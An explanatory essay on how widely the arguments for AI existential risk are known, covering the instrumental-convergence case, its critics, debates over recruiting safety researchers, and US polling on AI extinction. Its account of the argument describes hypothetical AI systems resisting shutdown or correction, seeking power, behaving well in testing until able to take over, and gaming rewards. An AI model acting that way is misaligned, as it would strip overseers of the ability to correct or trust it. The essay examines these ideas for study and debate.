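# How widely the arguments for AI existential risk are known, and whether they reach the people who could do safety research

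## The arguments, and what it means to know them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could improve its own design might soon surpass human intelligence. From 2008 onwards, Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine might come into conflict with people almost regardless of its task. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

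Safety research is technical work meant to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Some safety researchers believe that very few other people could do this work well, and that many of those few have never encountered the arguments that AI poses this risk, or have encountered only a caricature of them. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as having encountered an argument, which surveys measure in quite different ways.

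### The argument in steps

Several versions circulate. Most of them share these steps:

1. AI companies build systems that are more capable than people at the things that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and these systems make plans and carry them out.
2. Some of the systems end up with goals that differ from what their designers intended.
3. Whatever the goal, a capable system does better at it by staying switched on, keeping the goal it has and gaining resources, so it has a reason to resist people who try to stop or correct it.
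4. Because the system is more capable than the people, they lose, and they get no second try.

The word "goal" implies less here than in ordinary speech. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes about the bleakest view of any research group in the field. Its statement *The Problem* (2025) treats a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition because it plays to win against every opponent and finds another plan when one is blocked. It has no feelings about the pieces it captures and takes them only because that helps it win. So the argument doesn't assume that AI systems hate people or are conscious, and someone who rejects it because machines cannot hate people has misunderstood it.

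Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, gives an example that Thorstad (2026) quotes in order to attack it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours, because trials on the whole human population are the quickest way to find a cure. The designers wanted a cure, but also many other things they never thought to mention. The example can be extended to the third step, because a system that is turned off can't cure anything, so the same goal that made it useful also gives it a reason to stop people from turning it off.

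The second step is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Small systems already show it in two forms. In the first, the designers reward the wrong thing. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. In the second, the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training. When an agent trained to open chests with keys was put in a setting full of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. A better reward would have fixed the first failure but not obviously the second. MIRI regards the second kind as deeper because it means that developers cannot reliably put any particular goal into a system, good or bad.

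Instrumental convergence, the third step, is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an intelligent system would not necessarily be kind. An agent that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to survive if its goal concerns the future and its survival would help achieve it. It has a similar reason to stop others from changing its goal, because with a new goal it would stop working on the old one. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain.

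The last step makes this different from an ordinary industrial accident. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist being cleaned up. MIRI adds that a system may behave well in testing only because it has no chance of taking over. Engineers therefore learn little from that behaviour about what the system will do once it has the chance, and if it failed then, they would not survive to learn from the failure.

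Carlsmith also divided the whole argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises are that (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build capable systems that plan and understand what power would do for them; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive; (4) people deploy some of these systems, which then seek power and cause over a trillion dollars in damage; (5) this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the total is their product. Someone who gives every premise 60 per cent thinks each step more likely than not, but gets a total under 5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the total is about 26 per cent. Carlsmith's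 own total was about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. MIRI's research leadership, which also knows the argument well, puts extinction at upward of 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon, though it is answering a slightly different question.

Versions of the argument also differ in content. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) outlines a version in which AI systems improve themselves in a rapid, self-reinforcing cycle, while Carlsmith puts much less weight on that. A researcher who has heard only the fast version and thinks it absurd has not yet rejected the slower one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different route, in which smaller AI-driven harms wear down economic and political structures until a shock causes a collapse.

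### Ways of rejecting it

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which the argument could fail and humanity come through:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the dangerous research.
- Very powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying anyone.
- People reliably detect the systems that would, and disable them.

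They think that each story faces serious trouble, and that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in them to rule out any significant risk.

Other critics would not accept that framing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI is a tool that people can keep control of, that its large effects will take decades, and that "superintelligence" as people usually conceive it is incoherent. Some philosophers deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe at all. And a popular objection, which Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry have pressed, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. A person can hold that last view while granting every step of the argument, since it concerns what deserves attention first. (Swoboda and colleagues find the objection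 weak. They see no evidence, for one thing, that talk of extinction drove the investment boom that critics blame on it.)

Thorstad's objection is narrower and harder to answer. He grants that power might help an agent with most of its goals, but says it does not follow that the agent would pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone else. Money would help him with most of his goals too, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other things. He also tried Russell's case on GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model available. It listed sensible strategies when he asked it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and when he asked about infecting everybody with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

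MIRI's answer is that a system can respond to an ethics test the way its developers want without having the values being tested. Current language models plainly understand what people want to a high degree. The main question is whether that understanding would govern a system's conduct once it was far more capable and had a real chance to act otherwise. One chat with GPT-4o cannot settle that, though it does make the cancer story, read literally, look dated. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fairly points out that criticism like Thorstad's finds a lack of support for the thesis but does not show that the thesis is false.

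None of these people lacks information. Neither does Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about this subject. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the argument in order to list the weaknesses she sees in it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers such as the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy reason about AI, found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premise types on any given topic. This evidence covers people who argue in public, so it leaves out researchers who have never thought about the matter. Still, it is clearly wrong to assume that anyone who has not accepted the argument has not heard it.

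### Four levels of knowing

Awareness, familiarity, acceptance and priority are distinct. Awareness means having heard that AI might cause human extinction, without necessarily understanding or believing it. Familiarity means being able to say what an argument or concept is, but surveys almost never test this, so the term usually refers to respondents' ratings of themselves. Acceptance means judging an argument sound, or the risk real enough to matter. Priority means ranking the risk above other concerns.

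People do not always pass through these levels in order. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their familiarity with concepts on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". About half agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Researchers also confuse the levels. Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The paper's tables show that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and some of the rest had presumably heard the name.

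People can hear about AI existential risk, and even worry about it, without knowing the arguments for it. Marta, an invented respondent, works on battery chemistry. She has seen headlines about AI and extinction but has never read the case for it. She finds the thought worrying when somebody brings it up, but she worries more about the climate.

| The interviewer asks | Marta answers | The analyst records |
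| --- | --- | --- |
| Have you heard that AI might cause human extinction? | Yes | Aware |
| How familiar are you with instrumental convergence? | Never heard of it | Unfamiliar |
| How concerned are you that people could lose control of advanced AI? | Somewhat concerned | Concerned |
| Which should governments tackle first: climate change, pandemics, nuclear war or AI? | Climate change | Not prioritising |

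Marta's views are the same across the rows, yet someone could quote the first to show that the message had got through, or the second to show that it had not. Her concern is only a weak form of acceptance, because she has no argument in mind that she could judge. She might also sign the 2023 statement, which called for making the risk "a global priority", because that phrase allows any number of other priorities. Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction, while Cappelen and colleagues include a loss of human autonomy, so two questions about "existential risk" may be about different things.

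Marta's interviewer used prompted questions, which bring up a subject and ask for a reaction. The subject here could be the risk itself, a term from the argument for it, or AI as one item on a list. An unprompted question does not mention AI risk, so respondents must raise it themselves. Asked only for the world's biggest problems, Marta would say climate change, then perhaps war or housing, and would not mention AI. Prompted questions tend to overstate concern, because some of it is a reaction to an idea the interviewer has just supplied. Unprompted questions miss people who know the argument well but were thinking of something else, so they come closer to measuring priority than awareness.

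The response rate, the share of invited people who reply, can be low for surveys of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates a rate of about 10 per cent. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but self-selection does if the two groups differ on what the survey is studying. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 invited researchers know the argument, and that 40 of them reply because the subject interests them, while only 60 of the other 800 reply. The response rate is 10 per cent, but 40 per cent of the replies come from people who know the argument, twice the true share. A survey could instead underestimate that share if people who know the argument are tired of being asked about it, but an overestimate seems more likely when the survey announces AI safety as its subject. Field compares safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately,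 which helps a little, but this can't show what the academics who didn't reply would have said.

How many of the people who could do useful safety research have never heard the argument, or have heard only a caricature of it? If more of them heard the actual argument, how many would accept it, change jobs and find a place to do the work?

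## The claim that able people are few and have not been reached

The claim combines two complaints from different people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, holds that hardly anyone can do the safety research that matters. As a doctoral student, Alex Turner complained that much of the AI research community did not know there was a problem to work on. Together the complaints suggest that a few people could help a great deal but that nobody has told them about the problem. Yudkowsky does not draw that conclusion, and his reasons count against it.

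### Yudkowsky on who could do the work

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The last few concern the people working on safety. He thinks that most of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that the field cannot tell real progress from the appearance of it, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He thinks the field lacks people who notice lethal difficulties without anyone having to persuade them. He admits that he finds this ability opaque and does not know how to teach it. He would count someone as a core researcher only if they could have written the list from scratch, and does not think agreeing with it is enough.

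Yudkowsky doesn't expect famous geniuses from other fields to make up for the shortage of able people. They mostly come from fields where people can soon tell whether a result is good, and they may do badly on a problem where nobody can tell for years whether an idea was any use. They also chose fields in which their brilliance would show. And since the ability he has in mind is rare, any particular one of them probably lacks it anyway. So he thinks it would be a mistake to pay a group of them $5 million each and expect great work. They would not know where the real difficulties lie, and the people paying could not judge the results.

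He concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading have better odds than a random person. He also writes that in a world that survived, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress, which is in tension with his doubts about whether talent transfers from other fields. He does not think the problem is beyond human science. According to MIRI's list, people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His claim that able people are rare is therefore about who could solve it before a deadline and on the first try.

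Yudkowsky's evidence that able people are few and have not been reached is mostly his own experience. He had worked on the problem for 21 years, had tried hard to find or train a replacement, and was still the one writing the list in *AGI Ruin*. That is some evidence, but he mentions that someone else may have had the knowledge and been unable to write it up. Others may have thought the argument mistaken, or thought other work a better use of their time. One commenter under *AGI Ruin* sympathised with the complaint that nobody else was adding to the list, but doubted that Yudkowsky had worked everything out unprompted, given what he has written about changing his own mind.

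Yudkowsky's standard also implies that outreach cannot find any able people, because if ability includes noticing the danger unprompted, anyone who still needs to be told about it lacks ability. He comes close to saying this, since he finds it hard to hope for real work from somebody who had been waiting for a persuasive argument. This seems too strong. A mathematician who has never thought seriously about advanced AI has had no chance to notice anything about it, and nobody knows whether she would spot the difficulties if she did.

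### Writing for a few readers

For years MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, behaved as though it could find able people and teach them. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts, the Sequences, which became the core reading of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Forum members who organised a rerun of the posts admitted, in *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns*, that reading them felt like work and that many people never got round to it. The institute also tried to reach a wider audience. The projects it offered visiting fellows in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) included popular articles and videos to improve understanding of AI risk among "key groups".

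By 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, was aiming at young mathematicians and computer scientists. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* he argued that the young are more open to radical ideas, have less of a career to protect, and are better at inventing new mathematics. One of his best tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky that, according to Muehlhauser, a surprising share of people in mathematics and computing departments had read. He also planned a summer camp for gifted school pupils, at a cost of about $30,000, and wanted to post books on global catastrophes to lists of bright students. (A reader asked whether he would really turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60. He said that obviously he would not.)

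Four days later the institute described the people it wanted in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). They had to be highly intelligent, with mathematical ability probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and also trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. The institute called them "superhero mathematicians" and conceded that the number of such people on Earth might be very close to zero. The olympiad produces fewer than 500 medallists a year. If one in five of them met each of the other five requirements, and the requirements were independent, about one suitable person would appear every six years.

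Commitment to reducing AI risk differs from the other requirements because people can't be committed to reducing a risk they have never heard of. Few people qualified partly because few had encountered the arguments and accepted them, so the number who qualified was not a measure of talent alone. The institute partly recognized this. It proposed to start with people who had the mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk and rationality, concentrate on the few who became committed, and try out the best for three months.

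Several medallists commented on the plan. One, a gold medallist from a country that had only ever had four, said that nobody had contacted him in 20 years with a project that needed mathematical talent. A silver medallist in the sister contest for programming had heard from many companies, mostly in quantitative finance and technology. These are anecdotes from people who were already reading LessWrong, so they show that recruiters missed some talented people, but not that the arguments failed to reach them. Paul Christiano, who became one of the best-known alignment researchers, had a silver medal, but he thought that he had barely earned it and that people very similar to him usually had no medal.

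In October 2013, Muehlhauser still wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" on the problem, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of a meeting between the institute and some of its critics. Yudkowsky wanted a community that would do research rather than influence other people. By his own account in 2022, it had not produced anyone who could replace him.

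### Turner on who has heard

The other half of the claim, that able people have not been reached, comes from a question that Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked on LessWrong. He wrote that much of the AI research community was unaware of the alignment problem and that he had seen little discussion of how to change that. He was relying on his own experience, and there has been a great deal of public argument about AI since, so his post is very weak evidence of what researchers know today.

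By his own account, Turner found the Harry Potter story, read the Sequences, and came to regard alignment as a serious problem. He did not decide that it was the main one until well after that, when he had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. So the writing meant for a few exceptional readers persuaded at least one person who went on to do alignment research, but it took about a year. Turner thought this route too slow to recommend to others. He asked instead how to persuade a friend, and compared professors, who have more influence but might dismiss the idea, with fellow students, who might listen.

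Turner also thought that the field probably needed substantially more people, and nothing in his question suggests that only a handful of people on Earth could do the work. Each man therefore asserts only half of the claim. Yudkowsky says that able people are few but doubts that telling people helps, while Turner says that many people have not heard the arguments and wants to recruit widely.

Either part of the claim could be true without the other. Suppose that only 50 people could make real progress, that all of them have read the argument carefully, and that 45 think it mistaken. Repeating it to them would be pointless without a better argument or better evidence. Or suppose that 200,000 people could do useful work and most have only heard a version about killer robots. Then ordinary publicity, courses and job advertisements would do more than writing to a few exceptional people. Both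 parts must be true to justify the sense that one missed introduction might matter enormously.

### How much talent is outside

People often support the claim by pointing out that the communities where these arguments circulate most are small. The two main ones are effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalists, who grew up around LessWrong and related blogs. A generous estimate puts their combined size at 20,000 people worldwide. About 9,000 people have signed the best-known giving pledge, about 3,600 answered the effective altruism survey in 2022, and about 6,000 answered the 2024 survey of a popular rationalist blog. These figures suggest perhaps 10,000 people, which the estimate doubles to allow for those who drift in and out.

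The same estimate covers people with very high IQs. It assumes that community members have a median IQ of 128, with the usual spread. That median is a guess based on members' self-reports. The developed world has about 1.2 billion people, with an average IQ of 100. The published result is that the communities contain roughly 1 in 10,000 of the developed world's people with an IQ above 130, but the stated assumptions give about 9,000 out of 27 million, or 1 in 3,000. On either figure, nearly all of these people are outside the communities.

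The estimate for particular professions assumes that half of the members are in the United States and that they have the same mix of jobs as the people who answered a LessWrong survey.

| Profession | Number in the US | Estimated members | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineers | 4.4 million | 5,650 | 0.13% |
| Physicists | 21,000 | 320 | 1.5% |
| Lawyers | 1.3 million | 170 | 0.01% |

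The table's figure for physicists is based on 17 survey answers and is probably too high. But the table's errors would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that most able people are outside these communities. Safety organisations therefore have good reason to advertise jobs beyond their own circle and to ask outside experts for help.

People can know the arguments without belonging to either community, so low membership is not evidence that those outside have not heard them. One survey found that 6.7 per cent of American adults had heard of effective altruism, which would be about 17 million people, compared with some 10,000 American members, though hearing of the movement is not the same as hearing its case about AI. LeCun is outside both communities and has argued about AI risk in public for years. A software engineer among the 99.87 per cent who are not members may never have come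 across the argument, may have read it and been unconvinced, or may worry about it but need to keep their current income.

The count also doesn't show where people with the relevant ability are, because high IQ is at best a rough proxy for that ability. The communities could have far more than their share of these people if the ability is correlated with a taste for long arguments about strange possibilities, or less than their share if it is correlated with years of experience running large experiments.

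### The claim as a chain

A person who could do safety research has to pass several points before doing any, and the claim is easier to examine with each of them written out:

> new researchers = people able × share not yet reached × share who would accept × share who would move × share who would find a place

Each share is a fraction of the people who remain after the previous step, as with Carlsmith's premises. "Reached" means having encountered the argument itself, which takes more than awareness of the issue. "Move" means leaving a job or a line of study for safety research, and "find a place" means getting a post, a grant or a supervisor. The product is the number of researchers the field would gain if someone properly explained the argument to everyone who has not encountered it.

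As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people are able to do safety research and half of them have not heard the argument. If told, a fifth of those 5,000 would accept it, a tenth of those who accept it would try to change jobs, and half of those who try would find a position. Telling all 5,000 would then bring in 50 researchers. If only one in a hundred of those who try could find a position, the same effort would bring in one researcher, and a message twice as persuasive would bring in two. When one factor is close to zero, improving the others adds very few researchers, so a campaign to spread the argument can fail even if most able people have never heard it.

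These shares are hard to estimate. Many of the people who already know the argument went looking for it, so they probably accepted it at a higher rate than others would. The shares may also depend on one another. A senior professor is perhaps less likely than a student to accept the argument and to move into safety research, but much more likely to find a place there. Multiplying the shares also leaves out people who take safety jobs for the interesting work or the salary without first accepting the argument. Muehlhauser hoped to attract mathematicians who did not think AI risk was important by publishing a list of interesting open problems.

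Averages can also mislead if Yudkowsky is right about ability. In the example, one able person in 200 becomes a researcher. Suppose that five of the 10,000 could each do as much as 2,000 of the others, and that they are no more likely than anyone else to become researchers. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 1 in 40. On average, the field gains the work of about 100 ordinary researchers, but in 39 cases out of 40 it gains about 50, and in the remaining case more than 2,000.

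If only five people were able to do this research, a survey finding that a fifth of mathematicians accept the argument would give almost no information about those five. We would need to know whether they have heard the argument, what they made of it, and what would persuade them to leave their current work. Anyone who believes such people exist would do better to write to them by name, as people have done with Terence Tao and a few other mathematicians. But it is hard to know whom to write to, because the ability Yudkowsky describes, unlike a medal, can't be seen from outside.

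### Whether a few people do most of the work

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that very high ability matters. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers and found that those who excelled were especially capable of advancing knowledge later. Each additional point in the contest raised the chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, being highly cited and even winning a Fields Medal, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018). The competitors, who entered between 1981 and 2000, were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries. If ability stopped mattering above some threshold, a few more points should have predicted very little among them.

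This evidence makes it hard to dismiss as hero worship the claim that able people are few. But it comes from mathematics, where people can check a proof, and it doesn't show that the same people would be good at safety research. It also has no bearing on Yudkowsky's suspicion that great mathematicians may lack what the problem needs.

Agarwal and Gaulé's other main finding is that competitors from low-income countries went on to produce 34 per cent fewer publications than equally talented competitors from rich countries and received 56 per cent fewer citations, or about a third fewer per paper. The number of leading mathematicians is therefore a poor guide to how many people could have become one.

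These teenagers had represented their countries in mathematics, so their case does not support the claim that able people have not been reached. What stopped them came later and could have been a lack of money or teaching, visa problems, or the pull of a safer career. In the chain, they dropped out at the steps of moving and finding a place. If safety research loses people in the same way, telling more of them about it will not bring them in.

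*Who Becomes an Inventor in America* (2017) gives stronger evidence that exposure matters. Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. A gap remained among children with similar early maths scores. Children who grew up among inventors in a given technology were more likely to patent in that technology, a pattern that better schools in general would not explain. The researchers concluded that the United States has many "lost Einsteins", who would have made important inventions if they had been exposed to innovation as children.

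So talented people do miss whole fields because they have no contact with them. But Bell and colleagues studied the effect of growing up around people who worked in a field. A book in the post or a news story about extinction is much weaker contact, and there is no reason to expect it to have a similar effect. If the comparison holds at all, it favours Turner's idea of working through friends over Muehlhauser's idea of sending people books.

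### Whether ordinary researchers would do

Many people reject the claim that able people are few. They think competent engineers and researchers can do most of the useful work, and that safety research needs them as any other technical field does. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the 2013 meeting with Open Philanthropy, thought that Muehlhauser's talk of the most intelligent people was oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this work. A young mathematician who replied to the plan for a team argued that a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many who can understand and develop them, and that plenty of mathematicians happily see themselves as the second kind. He suggested that it might be much cheaper to hire more average mathematicians who met the other requirements.

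The work has also changed since 2012, when the institute expected its team to invent a great deal of new mathematics. Much safety research now consists of experimental work on trained models, such as building tests for deceptive behaviour, examining what happens inside a network, and checking whether a monitoring system catches what it should. This work requires good programming, careful experimental design and patience, which are not especially rare.

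Yudkowsky would reply that this is the noise he was complaining about. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can tell good safety research from bad before it is too late. Where people can check a result, for instance by seeing whether a test catches a planted fault, many ordinary researchers can make steady progress and correct one another's mistakes. But if the results that matter concern systems that nobody has built yet, and that might behave well until they had a chance to take over, a thousand competent people could work for years on the wrong thing without finding out. Both sorts of problem probably exist. The claim that few people are able looks false for the first sort, because if only one in a hundred of America's software engineers were good enough, that would still be 44,000 people. It may be true for the second, but then recruiters would have trouble recognising an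 able person.

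## What the public knows

Nobody has a list of the people who could do safety research, so nobody can poll them. But pollsters have asked the general public about AI and extinction many times, and the answers give a rough idea of how far the message has spread. In the spring of 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to take the risk seriously ranged from 4 to 61 per cent, depending on the question.

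### Naming AI without a prompt

Most polls on the subject use prompted questions, but the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more people to know about the danger, has repeated an unprompted one since December 2022. It asks respondents to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts respondents as aware if they name AI. Answers of "robots" or "computers" also count, but "technology" does not. Each survey uses Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 300 adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English.

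| Survey | Named AI | Rise since the last survey | Margin of error of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | ±6.3 |
| About August 2026 | 34% | 10 points | ±7.2 |

The table gives 95 per cent margins of error, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of a random sample of n people. For 34 per cent of 300 people, that is about 5 points either way. The figure for December 2025 also has a margin of almost 5 points, and the margin for the difference between the two figures is √(5.4² + 4.8²), or about 7 points. The true rise was therefore probably between 3 and 17 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the change. The rise of 3 points between 2023 and 2024 could easily be sampling error.

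The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been rising faster than in the previous two years, but the surveys are too small to show this. The latest rise was 1.25 points a month, against 0.45 a month over the 20 months before. That difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1.

The respondents are not a random sample of Americans, although the analysis so far treats them as one. People choose to join Prolific, and they may well use AI more than most. If they have always differed from other Americans in the same way, the level is wrong but the trend still means something. The trend would be misleading if Prolific's members had changed, for instance if they now had AI on their minds because more of the studies they take are about it. The Observatory calls its method rough. It admits that some respondents contradict themselves or don't take the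 question seriously, and it attaches little meaning to the 34 per cent on its own.

The question also misses people who have heard the argument but think three other things are likelier to kill everyone, because it allows only three answers. When a reader pointed this out under the December 2025 results, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that it probably made little difference, because few people have three other serious candidates. British answers to almost the same question suggest otherwise. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, put it to 1,452 adults on Prolific in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. The great majority gave three answers. Among all respondents, 58 per cent named climate change, 42 per cent nuclear and similar weapons, 37 per cent pandemics, 25 per cent events such as asteroid strikes, and only 9 per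 cent AI.

YouGov had asked a similar question in 2023, but let people tick up to three causes on a list. AI got 17 per cent and climate change only 38. People ticked about two boxes on average, which would explain why climate change did worse, but AI did better despite that. Rethink Priorities guesses that many people may find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may have thought of it already but worry that they would look silly if they wrote it down.

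The 34 per cent figure is therefore best read as a minimum for awareness among people like the respondents. It is almost useless for judging familiarity with the arguments, because someone who writes "robots" may only be remembering a film.

### When the pollster mentions AI

Several polls from the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, show how much the results depend on the question. The pollsters were the Observatory, YouGov, Rethink Priorities (2023) in April, Rethink Priorities (2023) in June, and Reuters/Ipsos, whose result The Star reported in *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

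| What Americans said, April to June 2023 | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction on a list | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Named AI, unprompted, among three causes of extinction | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Extinction by AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
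| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no date given | 44% | YouGov |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 59% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI could threaten civilisation | 61% | The Star |

Opinion can't have swung that far in two months, so most of the spread must come from the questions. Some set a date, while others let people consider the distant future. "Could threaten civilisation" is a much weaker claim than "will end the human race". "Concerned" is vague, because it may mean that someone thinks the outcome is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or worries about it often. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, 72 per cent answered only a little or not at all.

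Naming a cause also seems to create some of the concern, so polls that ask about AI alone may overstate it. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine particular causes, and 46 per cent were concerned about AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also be worried about humanity ending. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of people were concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes.

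Some details of wording don't matter. An earlier YouGov poll of 20,810 people had asked the question right after others about superhuman AI and the "profound risks" that technology leaders feared. Critics complained that those earlier questions were leading. YouGov removed them, let respondents say the outcome was impossible, and got 46 per cent both times.

Accurate reports of the same survey can give very different impressions of how likely the public thinks extinction is, depending on which statistic they cite. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 per cent, the median was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

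People may also agree with whatever a pollster suggests. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for people to control. But Android Central (2025) reported that 61 per cent in the same poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 per cent must therefore have thought it likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never surpass us. It's possible to hold both views, but it seems more likely that many of these people had not thought about either before they were asked.

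### Belief without priority

By 2026 many Americans said they believed in the risk, but few of them ranked AI among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Most of the voters who listed AI were therefore apparently concerned about something else, such as jobs.

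Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who thinks extinction is likely in 200 years, or who thinks politicians can do nothing about it, might sensibly rank the cost of living higher. And if some of the 27 per cent were reacting to an idea the pollster had just given them, we shouldn't expect it to change their priorities.

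General unease about AI is more common still. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that 80 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 people at random, so the result doesn't depend on who joins an online panel. The release included questions on jobs, deepfakes, data centres and military targeting, any of which could explain the concern, but none on extinction.

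A second release under the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September and did include a question about human survival. Seventy-three per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten it. A majority, 52 per cent, worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. People can fear misuse without having heard of the alignment problem or instrumental convergence, so the 73 per cent includes many who may never have come across the argument that safety researchers want them to hear.

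Two weeks earlier the London firm Public First had polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the breakdown: 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. That adds up to 63 per cent, which Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, rounded up to two-thirds. But the majority depends on the people who said "moderate", a word that could cover a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent one, and few people who give that answer can be terrified. (Only 26 per cent thought AI leaders were issuing these warnings as a marketing stunt.)

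Concern about AI fell for a time even though awareness did not. In YouGov's polling, the share of people concerned that AI would end the human race fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. The samples were large enough that the drop was probably real. Over roughly the same period, the Observatory's measure of awareness rose slightly or stayed flat. People may have become less worried as they got used to chatbots. Concern rose again after March 2025, according to YouGov. When YouGov asked instead whether "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41 per cent were concerned, so some apparent fear of AI may be fear of technology in general.

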